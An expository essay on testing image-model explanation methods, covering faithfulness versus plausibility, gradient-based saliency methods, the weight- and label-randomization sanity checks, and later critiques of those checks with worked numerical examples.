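# Testing whether explanations depend on a model and whether they help people understand it

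## Two questions about an explanation of a model

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird. Its behavior comes from its weights, numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. A deep network has millions of weights, and nobody can tell why it made a decision by reading them. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, procedures that take a model and an input and return something meant to show why the model gave its output. For images, these methods usually return an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which scores each pixel's importance and is viewed as a heat map.

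Checking such a map is hard because nobody has the correct one to compare it with. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares the maps that common attribution methods produced for Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, with the output of an edge detector. An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It needs no training and involves no model, so its output depends only on the image. Some of the attribution maps looked strikingly like the edge detector's output. A viewer who knows that the classifier answered "bird" can easily take an outline of the bird for the reason, even though the edge detector would produce the same outline if the classifier were different or broken.

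Whether an explanation depends on what the model learned is a separate question from whether it helps a person predict the model, judge it, or decide when to follow it. The edge drawing does not depend on what the model learned, because it is made without using the model. It might still help a radiologist notice a shadow she had missed, but it would carry no information about the classifier.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

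The standard terms for this gap come from work on language. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, how convincing it looks to a person. They describe systems in which a second program is trained on human-written explanations to produce a sentence justifying the first program's decision. The sentence can be fluent and sensible, but it may not match the first program's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

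They therefore conclude that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also rule out comparisons with answers that people supplied, because a model may be using something no person would think of, and an explanation of a mistaken output should expose the mistake.

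More surprisingly, Jacovi and Goldberg extend the rule to how well people perform. They imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though the highlighted text had no bearing on the classifier's decisions. If the task has only two possible answers, a reader who knows the right one could also use the highlights to predict the classifier's output, so asking people to predict the model would not avoid the problem. The example shows that better performance does not prove an explanation is faithful, but Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the explanations are still useful, since they help the imagined users make better decisions.

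Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, start from the user's side and want something close to what the punctuation system does. An explanation should look more reasonable when the model's decision is good and less reasonable when it is bad, so that an odd explanation serves as a warning. A system can meet that demand while being unfaithful by design, so they also require faithfulness. They doubt that plausibility brings understanding. A heat map that highlights a tumor agrees with what the doctor already knows, which can give the doctor the illusion of understanding the model. In their earlier study, neurosurgeons grading brain tumors preferred maps that missed some relevant features to maps that highlighted unexpected regions, because they could not make sense of the extra regions. If the model was using those regions, the doctors preferred the less faithful map.

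Understanding here means a person's grasp of how the model behaves. Researchers often measure it by simulatability, which is how well the person can predict the model's outputs. Trust is confidence in the model, and it differs from reliance, which is acting on the model's outputs. An explanation can raise trust without improving understanding.

Jacovi and Goldberg caution that an explanation simplifies the model, so it will deviate from the model on some inputs, and a critic can always find a counterexample. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful explanations are, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs, than keep proving that methods are not perfectly faithful.

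### The methods that recur

Seven explanation methods appear often in this literature. Below, $S(x)$ is the score a model gives to one class for an input $x$, and $x_i$ is a single pixel or other feature of $x$.

**Gradient.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear model, $S(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient:

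$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

A pixel's score is then how much the class score would change if the pixel changed slightly. This can give a score of zero to a pixel that matters, because the class score can level off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

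**Gradient times input** multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S / \partial x_i$. For a linear model without the constant $b$, the product $x_i w_i$ is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes two unwanted effects on images. If black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier depends on the ball. A sharp edge in the photograph can also produce a sharp edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

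**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues compare the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as an all-black image. They add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores always sum to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property they call completeness. In the example of the flat function, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so $x$ receives $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the whole of the change. For a linear model the gradient is $w$ everywhere, and the result is $(x_i - x'_i)\, w_i$. (Adebayo and colleagues print half this value in their own analysis of linear models, but completeness rules that out.)

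These three methods can differ even on a simple function. Let $S(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$ and let the input be $(1, 4)$. The gradient is $(2, -1)$, which ranks the first feature higher by absolute value. Gradient times input gives $(2, -4)$, which ranks the second higher. Integrated Gradients also gives $(2, -4)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, but gives $(0, -4)$ with a baseline of $(1, 0)$. All of these results correctly describe the same function, so "importance" has no single meaning that a map could get right or wrong.

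The straight line is also a choice. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the input $(1, 3)$ and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output to the first feature. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing and averages over the orders in which features could change, attributes half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. Several sets of axioms single out the straight line, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each of these results fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

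**SmoothGrad.** Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the image many times, compute a map for each noisy copy, and average:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} E(x + g_j), \qquad g_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They saw little change in the maps beyond about 50 copies. They argue that a local average means more than any one value, because the gradient at a pixel can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. That may be right, but they had no correct maps to compare with, and they judged the result by inspecting 200 images and finding the smoothed maps more visually coherent. They also grant that the speckle might accurately reflect how the network classifies, in which case smoothing makes the maps more plausible but less faithful.

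**Guided Backpropagation**, from *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), changes how the gradient travels back through the network. Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. The ordinary gradient flows back only through ReLUs that were active for the input. Guided Backpropagation also sets the gradient to zero at any ReLU where it is negative, so it keeps only what pushes the score up. Its maps are crisp. In the comparison by Adebayo and colleagues, maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to the edge detector's output.

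**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work from the last convolutional layer of an image network, where each of many small grids $A^k$ records how strongly some visual pattern is present at each place in the image. They average the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a single weight $\alpha_k$, add the grids together with those weights, and discard negative values:

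$$E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells for some standard networks. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by a Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

**LIME** (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) fits a simple, readable model that imitates the original model near a single input. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes LIME as a local surrogate that yields attribution scores.

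Adebayo and colleagues offer a reason why gradient-based maps can resemble edge drawings. They consider a network with one 3-by-3 filter, a layer of ReLUs, and a sum. Where the image is uniform, neighboring ReLUs are either all on or all off, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. Across an edge, some are on and some are off, so the gradient differs there and the edge appears in the map. This happens even before training, when the filter's weights are random. They tentatively suggest that something similar happens in networks with many layers.

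### Tests without people and tests with them

In 2017, researchers usually judged an explanation by looking at it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) criticized the field for relying on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it" and sorted possible evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a chosen formal property, such as how few features an explanation uses. This evaluation costs little, and Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly when earlier experiments with people have validated the property, when a method is still immature, or when a human experiment would be unethical.

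In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, often without special training. They might choose the better of two explanations. In the task Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. They might also say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Of these tasks, choosing the better explanation comes closest to measuring plausibility, and most studies of simulatability are based on forward simulation.

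Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real job, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. It is slow and expensive, but it directly tests whether the system serves its purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help other people do the same task.

A sanity check is an evaluation that needs no human participants. The researcher replaces the learned weights with random values, or trains a model on shuffled labels, and looks at whether the explanation changes. Dembinsky and colleagues, who sorted the metrics in 362 papers into 41 groups, list both procedures among measures of faithfulness. Sanity checks fit a little awkwardly into Doshi-Velez and Kim's category of evaluations without people, because they had in mind a formal proxy for what people find interpretable. A sanity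 check instead tests a minimum condition, since an explanation that stays the same when the weights are randomized cannot be about the learned weights. In 2018 Guided Backpropagation failed this condition, while the plain gradient and Grad-CAM met it. The reasoning has since been applied beyond image maps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the result in arguing that a check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it.

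User studies, which make up the human-grounded and application-grounded evaluations, cannot replace the sanity check. As Dembinsky and colleagues point out, a person who sees a strange map cannot tell whether the method or the model is faulty. The map may correctly show that the classifier depends on the background, or it may misrepresent a classifier that works well. A randomization test avoids this problem by keeping the method fixed and deliberately damaging the model.

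Some recent work measures both properties and combines them. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called REX that withholds a prediction when its explanation is poor. In the main experiments, an explanation counted as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible, with plausibility based on simulated human judgments. On data for telling sleep from wakefulness, REX ranked a good explanation above a poor one about 77% of the time, compared with 62% for a filter that was fitted to the human judgments alone. Part of this difference arose because REX received the faithfulness and stability scores as inputs and the other filter did not. Still, the human judgments were a weak guide to whether an explanation was faithful and stable.

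The two kinds of test also differ in what their results apply to. The result of a sanity check applies to a particular method and model. Adebayo and colleagues ran their checks on Inception v3 and on small networks trained to recognize digits and clothing, and a method that responds to the weights of one network could respond less to those of another. The result also depends on the choice of images and similarity measure, but not on who reads the explanation.

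A user study tests one combination of method, model, population and task, and changing any of the four can change the result. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a hospital bedside, where an explanation has to make sense in moments, with a scientist's study of a large biological dataset, where the reader may have days. They also expect the reader's expertise to matter. Dembinsky and colleagues cite studies in which ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and with the participants' cultural background. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with a row for every real task, a column for every method, and a measure of how well people did in each cell. Researchers could use it to work out what makes tasks alike and to predict the empty cells. They warned that the table would be expensive to build, because each cell needs an experiment in a real application. Without such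 a table, a finding that Grad-CAM helped doctors with one classifier and one diagnosis covers only that combination.

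## Testing whether an explanation depends on the learned weights

Adebayo and colleagues based their sanity checks on statistical randomization tests, which compare a real experiment with a copy in which one part is randomized. Their weight-randomization test randomizes the learned weights, and their label-randomization test randomizes the true labels of the training images.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

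The weight-randomization test has five steps.

1. Choose a set of inputs and explain the trained model's output for each one. Fix the set before looking at any maps, because, as Dembinsky and colleagues warn, judging a few examples by eye invites cherry-picking.
2. Copy the model and replace some or all of its weights with random numbers.
3. Explain the same inputs again, with the same method, the same settings and the same class score.
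4. Rescale every map to a common range, so that a difference in overall size does not count as a change. Adebayo and colleagues used the range from −1 to 1.
5. Compute how similar the two maps are for each input, and average over the inputs.

Write $E(x; \theta)$ for the map that a method gives for input $x$ on a model with weights $\theta$, $\tilde\theta$ for the randomized weights, and $s$ for the measure of similarity. The result is then

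$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(E(x_i; \theta),\, E(x_i; \tilde\theta)\big)$$

A high value means the maps would have looked much the same if the model had learned nothing. The rescaling loses some information, such as the completeness of Integrated Gradients. Adebayo and colleagues accept the loss because a viewer can't usually see that property in a heat map.

The second step has three versions. In full randomization, the researcher replaces all the weights at once. In cascading randomization, she starts with the top layer, the one nearest the output, and works down toward the image, making a new map at each stage. In independent randomization, she replaces one layer at a time while the others keep their learned weights. This shows which layers a map depends on.

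Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, randomizing its weights in 17 stages from the class scores downward. They also ran it on two small networks, one convolutional (it slides small filters across the image) and one fully connected (every unit feeds every unit in the next layer). They trained these networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They drew the random weights from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

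They measured similarity in four ways. The first two use Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks each map's pixels by score and correlates the ranks. It is 1 when the rankings match, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. The first uses signed scores, where a negative score counts against the class, and the second uses absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the two maps. The fourth correlates the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each part of a picture. They used SSIM and HOG only on the ImageNet maps, because both suit natural images.

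### The 2018 results

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomized the weights. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change on any network or dataset, however much of the network they randomized. Randomizing single layers produced the same pattern of results.

In a medical example from the paper's appendix, Adebayo and colleagues trained an Inception v4 network to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, then made a copy with completely random weights. The Guided Backpropagation maps from the two networks are virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist could not have used them to tell which network had been trained.

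Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of Inception v3. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG also stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The researchers did not count these two methods as passing or failing, and concluded that a person looking at such maps cannot tell a trained network from a randomized one.

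They traced the visible outline to the multiplication by the input. When they multiplied a fixed image by random vectors instead of gradients, the structure of the image dominated the product, especially for sparse images such as a white digit on black, where the black pixels score zero whatever the weights are.

### A four-pixel example

A linear model with four pixels can be checked by hand. The input is $(0, 0, 1, 4)$, so the first two pixels are black. The trained weights are $(3, -2, 1, 2)$ and the random ones are $(1, 2, -2, -1)$. Because the model is linear, the gradient map is the list of weights. The last row of the table shows a fake explanation method that returns the input without using the model.

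| Method | Map, trained weights | Map, random weights | Rank correlation, signed | Rank correlation, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −2, 1, 2) | (1, 2, −2, −1) | −0.2 | −0.71 |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0, 1, 8) | (0, 0, −2, −4) | −1 | 1 |
| Copy of the input | (0, 0, 1, 4) | (0, 0, 1, 4) | 1 | 1 |

For the gradient, the trained scores have the ranks $(4, 1, 2, 3)$, counting from the lowest, and the random scores have the ranks $(3, 4, 1, 2)$. The differences are 1, −3, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 12. Spearman's formula then gives

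$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{4\,(4^2 - 1)} = -0.2$$

In the other rows some scores are equal, and equal scores share the average of their ranks.

On absolute values, gradient times input gets the same perfect score as the fake method. The two black pixels come last in every map, so the weights can change only the order of the other two. Even if the random weights reverse that order, the absolute rank correlation is still 0.78, the lowest that any set of non-zero weights can produce.

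The signed result of −1 does depend on the draw, because both of the weights that mattered happened to be negative. If both had been positive, the correlation would have been positive. Over many draws in which each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the signed correlation averages zero.

### Shuffling the labels

Random weights are an extreme case, since no working model has them. In the label-randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues instead trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7. They trained it until it matched over 95% of these labels, which it could do only by memorizing them. On new images it did no better than guessing. For each test image, they then made one explanation map using this network and another using a network of the same design trained on the true labels, and compared the maps as before.

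The high training accuracy matters because a network that failed to fit the shuffled labels might still have weights close to its random starting ones, and the test would then repeat the weight test. At 95% accuracy, the network has learned its weights through training, but from labels that have no real relationship to the images. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same when the network is trained on these instead of the correct diagnoses, it doesn't explain anything about how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

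This test takes more computation than the first because it requires training a second network from scratch. Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on the small networks, with MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected pieces. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but they still had positive scores over most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them. The maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, and the digit was still easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could mistake those maps for legitimate explanations, even though the network had learned only noise.

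### Signed or absolute scores

The four-pixel example shows that a researcher can get opposite results from the same two maps by keeping or dropping the signs. I would choose based on what users of the explanation will see. Many tools display absolute values as a single-color heat map, which hides the signs, the only thing that changed in the example. The signed correlation is irrelevant for those tools. If a tool uses two colors to show evidence for and against a class, the signs are part of the explanation, so the signed correlation is relevant.

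A signed correlation near zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. In many classifiers, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below. Flipping the signs of those last weights flips the sign of the gradient everywhere, along with gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. A random draw is as likely to produce one set of last weights as its negative, so the signed correlation with the trained map averages zero once the top layer is random, even if the sizes of the scores still trace the photograph exactly. This probably explains the sudden drop in the 2018 results, and why the signed curves for the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients coincided on Inception v3. Using signed or absolute values makes no difference for Grad-CAM, because it discards negative values.

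Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, score change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps, so a map whose signs have all flipped counts as unchanged. Gradient times input in the four-pixel example would score zero, the same as the copy of the input. This is sensible if only the location of the highlighted pixels matters, but the score would hide a change from evidence for a tumor to evidence against it.

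### The measure of similarity

The remaining measures also disagree with each other, in no consistent direction. In the 2018 experiments on Inception v3, Grad-CAM passed overall, but its SSIM curve was at the top with those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found the reverse after re-initializing the final layers of VGG16, an image classifier. The maps from one method, SplitLRP, kept a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a signed rank correlation of about 1.00, while their SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. Anyone using only SSIM would have concluded that the maps depended heavily on those layers.

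Cosine similarity can be high even when two maps rank the patches in opposite orders. It measures the angle between the maps, treated as lists of numbers, without first subtracting each map's average. For example, the four-patch maps $(0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24)$ and $(0.24, 0.25, 0.25, 0.26)$ have a rank correlation of −1 but a cosine similarity above 0.99. All the scores are positive and nearly equal, so the average that the maps share affects the cosine similarity far more than the small differences that determine the ranking.

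Angelakis (2026) ran into this problem in *qZACH-ViT*, which presents a small classifier for medical images. The model divides each image into 196 patches and produces a prediction and a map of patch scores, which are all positive and add up to 1. Angelakis randomized all the weights and compared the maps before and after for 28 images, four from each of seven datasets. He measured cosine similarity, rank correlation and the overlap between the top 10% of patches in each map. For two unrelated rankings, the overlap would be about 0.10.

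| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| qZACH-ViT's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The two rollout methods trace how information moves between patches, and RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. By cosine similarity, the model's own map barely changed when the model lost everything it had learned. But the patches the map highlighted most before and after the loss overlapped hardly more than they would by chance. The overlap is the better measure here, since people look at a heat map to find the bright patches.

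The choice of measure also changes which method comes out best. Integrated Gradients changed the most on cosine similarity and on Angelakis's fourth measure, a distance between probability distributions. But its top-patch overlap of 0.225 is the second highest of the six methods, which means it changed less than most of them on that measure. His table therefore doesn't support his claim that Integrated Gradients is the most clearly sensitive under all four measures. With 28 images, I wouldn't put much weight on the exact order of the methods on any measure.

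Reporting several measures reduces the risk that a favorable result depends on which measure was chosen. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports three for a method called SEAMS, whose maps can look like the output of an edge detector. After full randomization, on 100 ImageNet images, the Pearson correlation between the old and new maps was 0.278, the cosine similarity was 0.357, and the overlap of the selected regions (the area both maps select divided by the area either selects) was 0.042. The overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the regions. For example, two unrelated regions that each cover a tenth of the image would overlap by about 0.05. All three numbers are low, so it is hard to argue that SEAMS merely traces edges.

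*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proposes comparing backward passes instead of maps. It treats the backward pass, in which an explanation method works from the output back to the pixels, as a collection of weighted paths through the network, and measures the distance between the paths in the trained and randomized networks. That distance can separate the two networks even when the maps look alike, so the method's calculation may depend on the weights although its output hardly does. This may help a developer work out where the information gets lost, but a person who sees only the map still can't tell the two networks apart.

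### How much to randomize

Full randomization gives a single number for whether an explanation depends on the learned weights. Cascading randomization takes more work but shows at what point the map starts to change, and independent randomization shows the effect of each layer separately. The three tests can give different results, for example when a method responds to early layers but ignores late ones, as SplitLRP seems to do in VGG16 on two of the three measures. Researchers have also objected to the cascade's top-down order.

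Cedro and Chlebus re-initialized ten randomly chosen layers in networks of very different depths. By the layer counts in the networks' names, ten layers is over half of ResNet-18 but about a tenth of ResNet-101. The deeper network's maps still changed more for four of the five methods tested. Two versions of ResNet-50 allow a fairer comparison because they have the same architecture. Integrated Gradients had a change score of 0.713 in the version trained from scratch on pictures of pets and 0.994 in the version first trained on ImageNet. Grad-CAM's scores were 0.593 and 0.904. How much a map depends on the learned weights therefore varies with how the model was trained, even for the same method and architecture.

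### What to compare the result with

Whether a correlation of 0.3 between the trained and randomized maps would be high depends on how unrelated maps score. To find this baseline, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images with masks of Gaussian noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero. The baseline is not always zero, however, since two masks of uniform noise had a HOG similarity of 0.078.

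Noise is a lenient standard, though, because a network with random weights still has an architecture and still receives the image. Adebayo and colleagues point out that untrained networks can do useful things with images, such as removing noise from them. Two random networks of the same design may well produce similar maps for the same photograph, even though neither has been trained.

*GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how much explanations agree because of the shared architecture and input alone. Its tool explains a weather model's forecasts by scoring the inputs, which are fields such as temperature and humidity at points across the globe. The researchers randomized all the weights five times with different seeds and made four comparisons: the trained model's explanation with those of the random models, the random models' explanations with each other,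 and each kind of explanation with the input. If the similarity among the random models' explanations is close to 1, the method mostly displays the architecture and input, whatever the trained model does. In the four-pixel example, the absolute rank correlation between any two random models' explanations is at least 0.78, which would have revealed the influence of the black pixels.

For a forecast made during Hurricane Laura in 2020, the random models' Integrated Gradients explanations were always more like each other than like the trained model's, so training changed the explanation more than changing the seed did. The result held for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for the 50 with the model's largest errors, and gradient times input did about as well. Lucatelli and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients did better here than in the earlier literature.

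They also had to measure similarity with Pearson's correlation instead of Spearman's. Each forecast depends mostly on nearby points, so nearly all of the roughly 4.8 million input scores are close to zero. These would have inflated Spearman's correlation, much as the black pixels do in the four-pixel example. When compared with the input, the maps had almost no spatial resemblance to the weather fields. One weakness was that the tool's ranking of the fields by total importance partly followed how large the input values were.

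## What passing or failing the weight test shows

An engineer who suspects that a classifier has learned the wrong thing needs an explanation that depends on the learned weights, because a good classifier and a bad one with the same architecture differ only in their weights. A method that returns the same map for both can't help the engineer tell them apart. The weight-randomization test can therefore rule out a method for this kind of task, but not for tasks where the reader only needs help with the image.

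Passing the test does not show that a method is suitable for any particular task. For example, a method could compute the gradient and then reverse the ranking, giving the highest score to the pixel with the smallest gradient. Reversing both of the rankings that the test compares leaves their rank correlation unchanged, so this method would get the same result as the gradient even though it points people to the pixels that matter least. *GeoXplain* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining weather models, likewise treats a pass as necessary for a trustworthy map but not as proof that the map is scientifically valid.

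A high similarity score rules out a method only if the score reflects the part of the map that carries information about the weights, and if a correct map would change when the weights do. Critics of the 2018 results have challenged both assumptions.

### Signs and black pixels

The earliest challenge was a reply to a workshop paper that came before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had reported that networks with random and learned weights produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, defended Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent. They attributed the similarity to the analysis, which ignored the signs of the scores and counted pixels that score zero on every network.

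Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all of them a score of zero, whatever the weights are. Suppose that a share $p$ of the pixels score zero in both maps and that the absolute scores of the others are unrelated. The zeros take the lowest ranks in both maps, and for a large image the expected rank correlation works out at

$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

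The correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are. A nearly perfect correlation could therefore come from two networks that have nothing in common.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute scores fell sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, then leveled off at about 0.4. That is roughly the level expected by chance, because Integrated Gradients multiplies by each pixel's brightness. Maps made by multiplying the digits by random vectors had an average correlation of 0.424. With the signs kept and the black pixels included, the correlation fell to 0.0.

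The result for absolute scores is more convincing than the one for signed scores, because sign flips alone can bring a signed correlation to zero. The sizes of the scores changed as well. So Integrated Gradients depends on the learned weights, at least for the 50 digits that Sundararajan and Taly examined. They don't claim that viewers can see this dependence or that the method is trustworthy. They suggest showing positive and negative scores in separate color channels, and agree that researchers need to study how people read the maps.

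### Tasks that make maps look alike

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the tasks in the 2018 experiments made some methods fail. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network would highlight the digit, but so might a correct map for a random network, which has nothing else to respond to. The two maps could then look alike even if the method depended heavily on the weights. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem, since many show one centered object that determines the label.

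Yona and Greenfeld express this as a causal graph with four parts: the task $T$, the image $X$, the model $M$ (trained or random) and the map $S$. The task determines what the trained model learns and which images the researcher tests, and the model and the image together determine the map. This creates a second path between model and map, $M \leftarrow T \rightarrow X \rightarrow S$, known in causal inference as a back-door path. Such a path can make two things appear related even if neither affects the other. Their remedy is to take the task into account:

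$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random one. If the researcher includes only ordinary tasks, the formula reduces to the original test.

Confounding may be the wrong name for the problem, because the test compares two maps of the same image, which already blocks the back-door path. The formula is more useful as a point about generalization, since a method may give similar maps for trained and random models on one task and very different maps on another.

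Experiments support this. In one, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with 50% probability and trained a network to recognize which images were damaged. On undamaged digits, this network's Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network, although the method had failed the weight test on the same kind of image when the task was to name the digit.

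In another experiment, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side in random order. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class of the picture from the first group. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 until it reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted only the picture that determined the label. For a random network and for a pretrained one that had not been fine-tuned, both methods highlighted both pictures.

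Guided Backpropagation passes on these tasks, so it does not always ignore the weights. Yona and Greenfeld support this with example maps rather than similarity scores, but the differences are large enough to see. The finding offers little help with ordinary digit or photo classifiers, where the maps from trained and random networks still look alike. It suggests that a better way to choose a method for a particular job is to build a task where the relevant part of the image is known and see whether the method finds it.

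### What remains when the top layers are random

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the order of the cascading test. Randomizing from the top down leaves the lower layers intact until late in the test. Write the network as

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which still have their learned weights, and $g$ for the upper layers with random weights $\theta_R$. If $\phi$ does not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, nothing built on top of $\phi$ can respond to it either. A faithful map should give the lake a low score both before and after the randomization, so the two maps should stay partly similar.

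Binder and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by keeping everything up to layer 12 and randomizing the rest five times. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that start with the class score and divide it among the units of each layer, layer by layer, down to the pixels. In these maps, the lake and grass stayed unimportant, and the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick remained visible. The workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues had made the related conjecture that low-level features dominate the explanations and that the architecture strongly shapes those features.

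Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two groups of units feed the same unit in a random layer, and every output in the strong group is at least $K$ times as large as any in the weak group. If the strong group pushes the unit up, the probability that the weak group pushes it up even more is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{strong}}}{n_{\text{weak}}}}\right)$$

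where $n$ is the number of units in each group. For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3%. The parts of the image that excited the lower layers most will therefore usually contribute most to the output, even though the output itself has changed.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. Randomizing the layer doesn't change the input carried past it. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the model's scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals, and the LRP maps barely changed. Since the model was still doing much the same thing, a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

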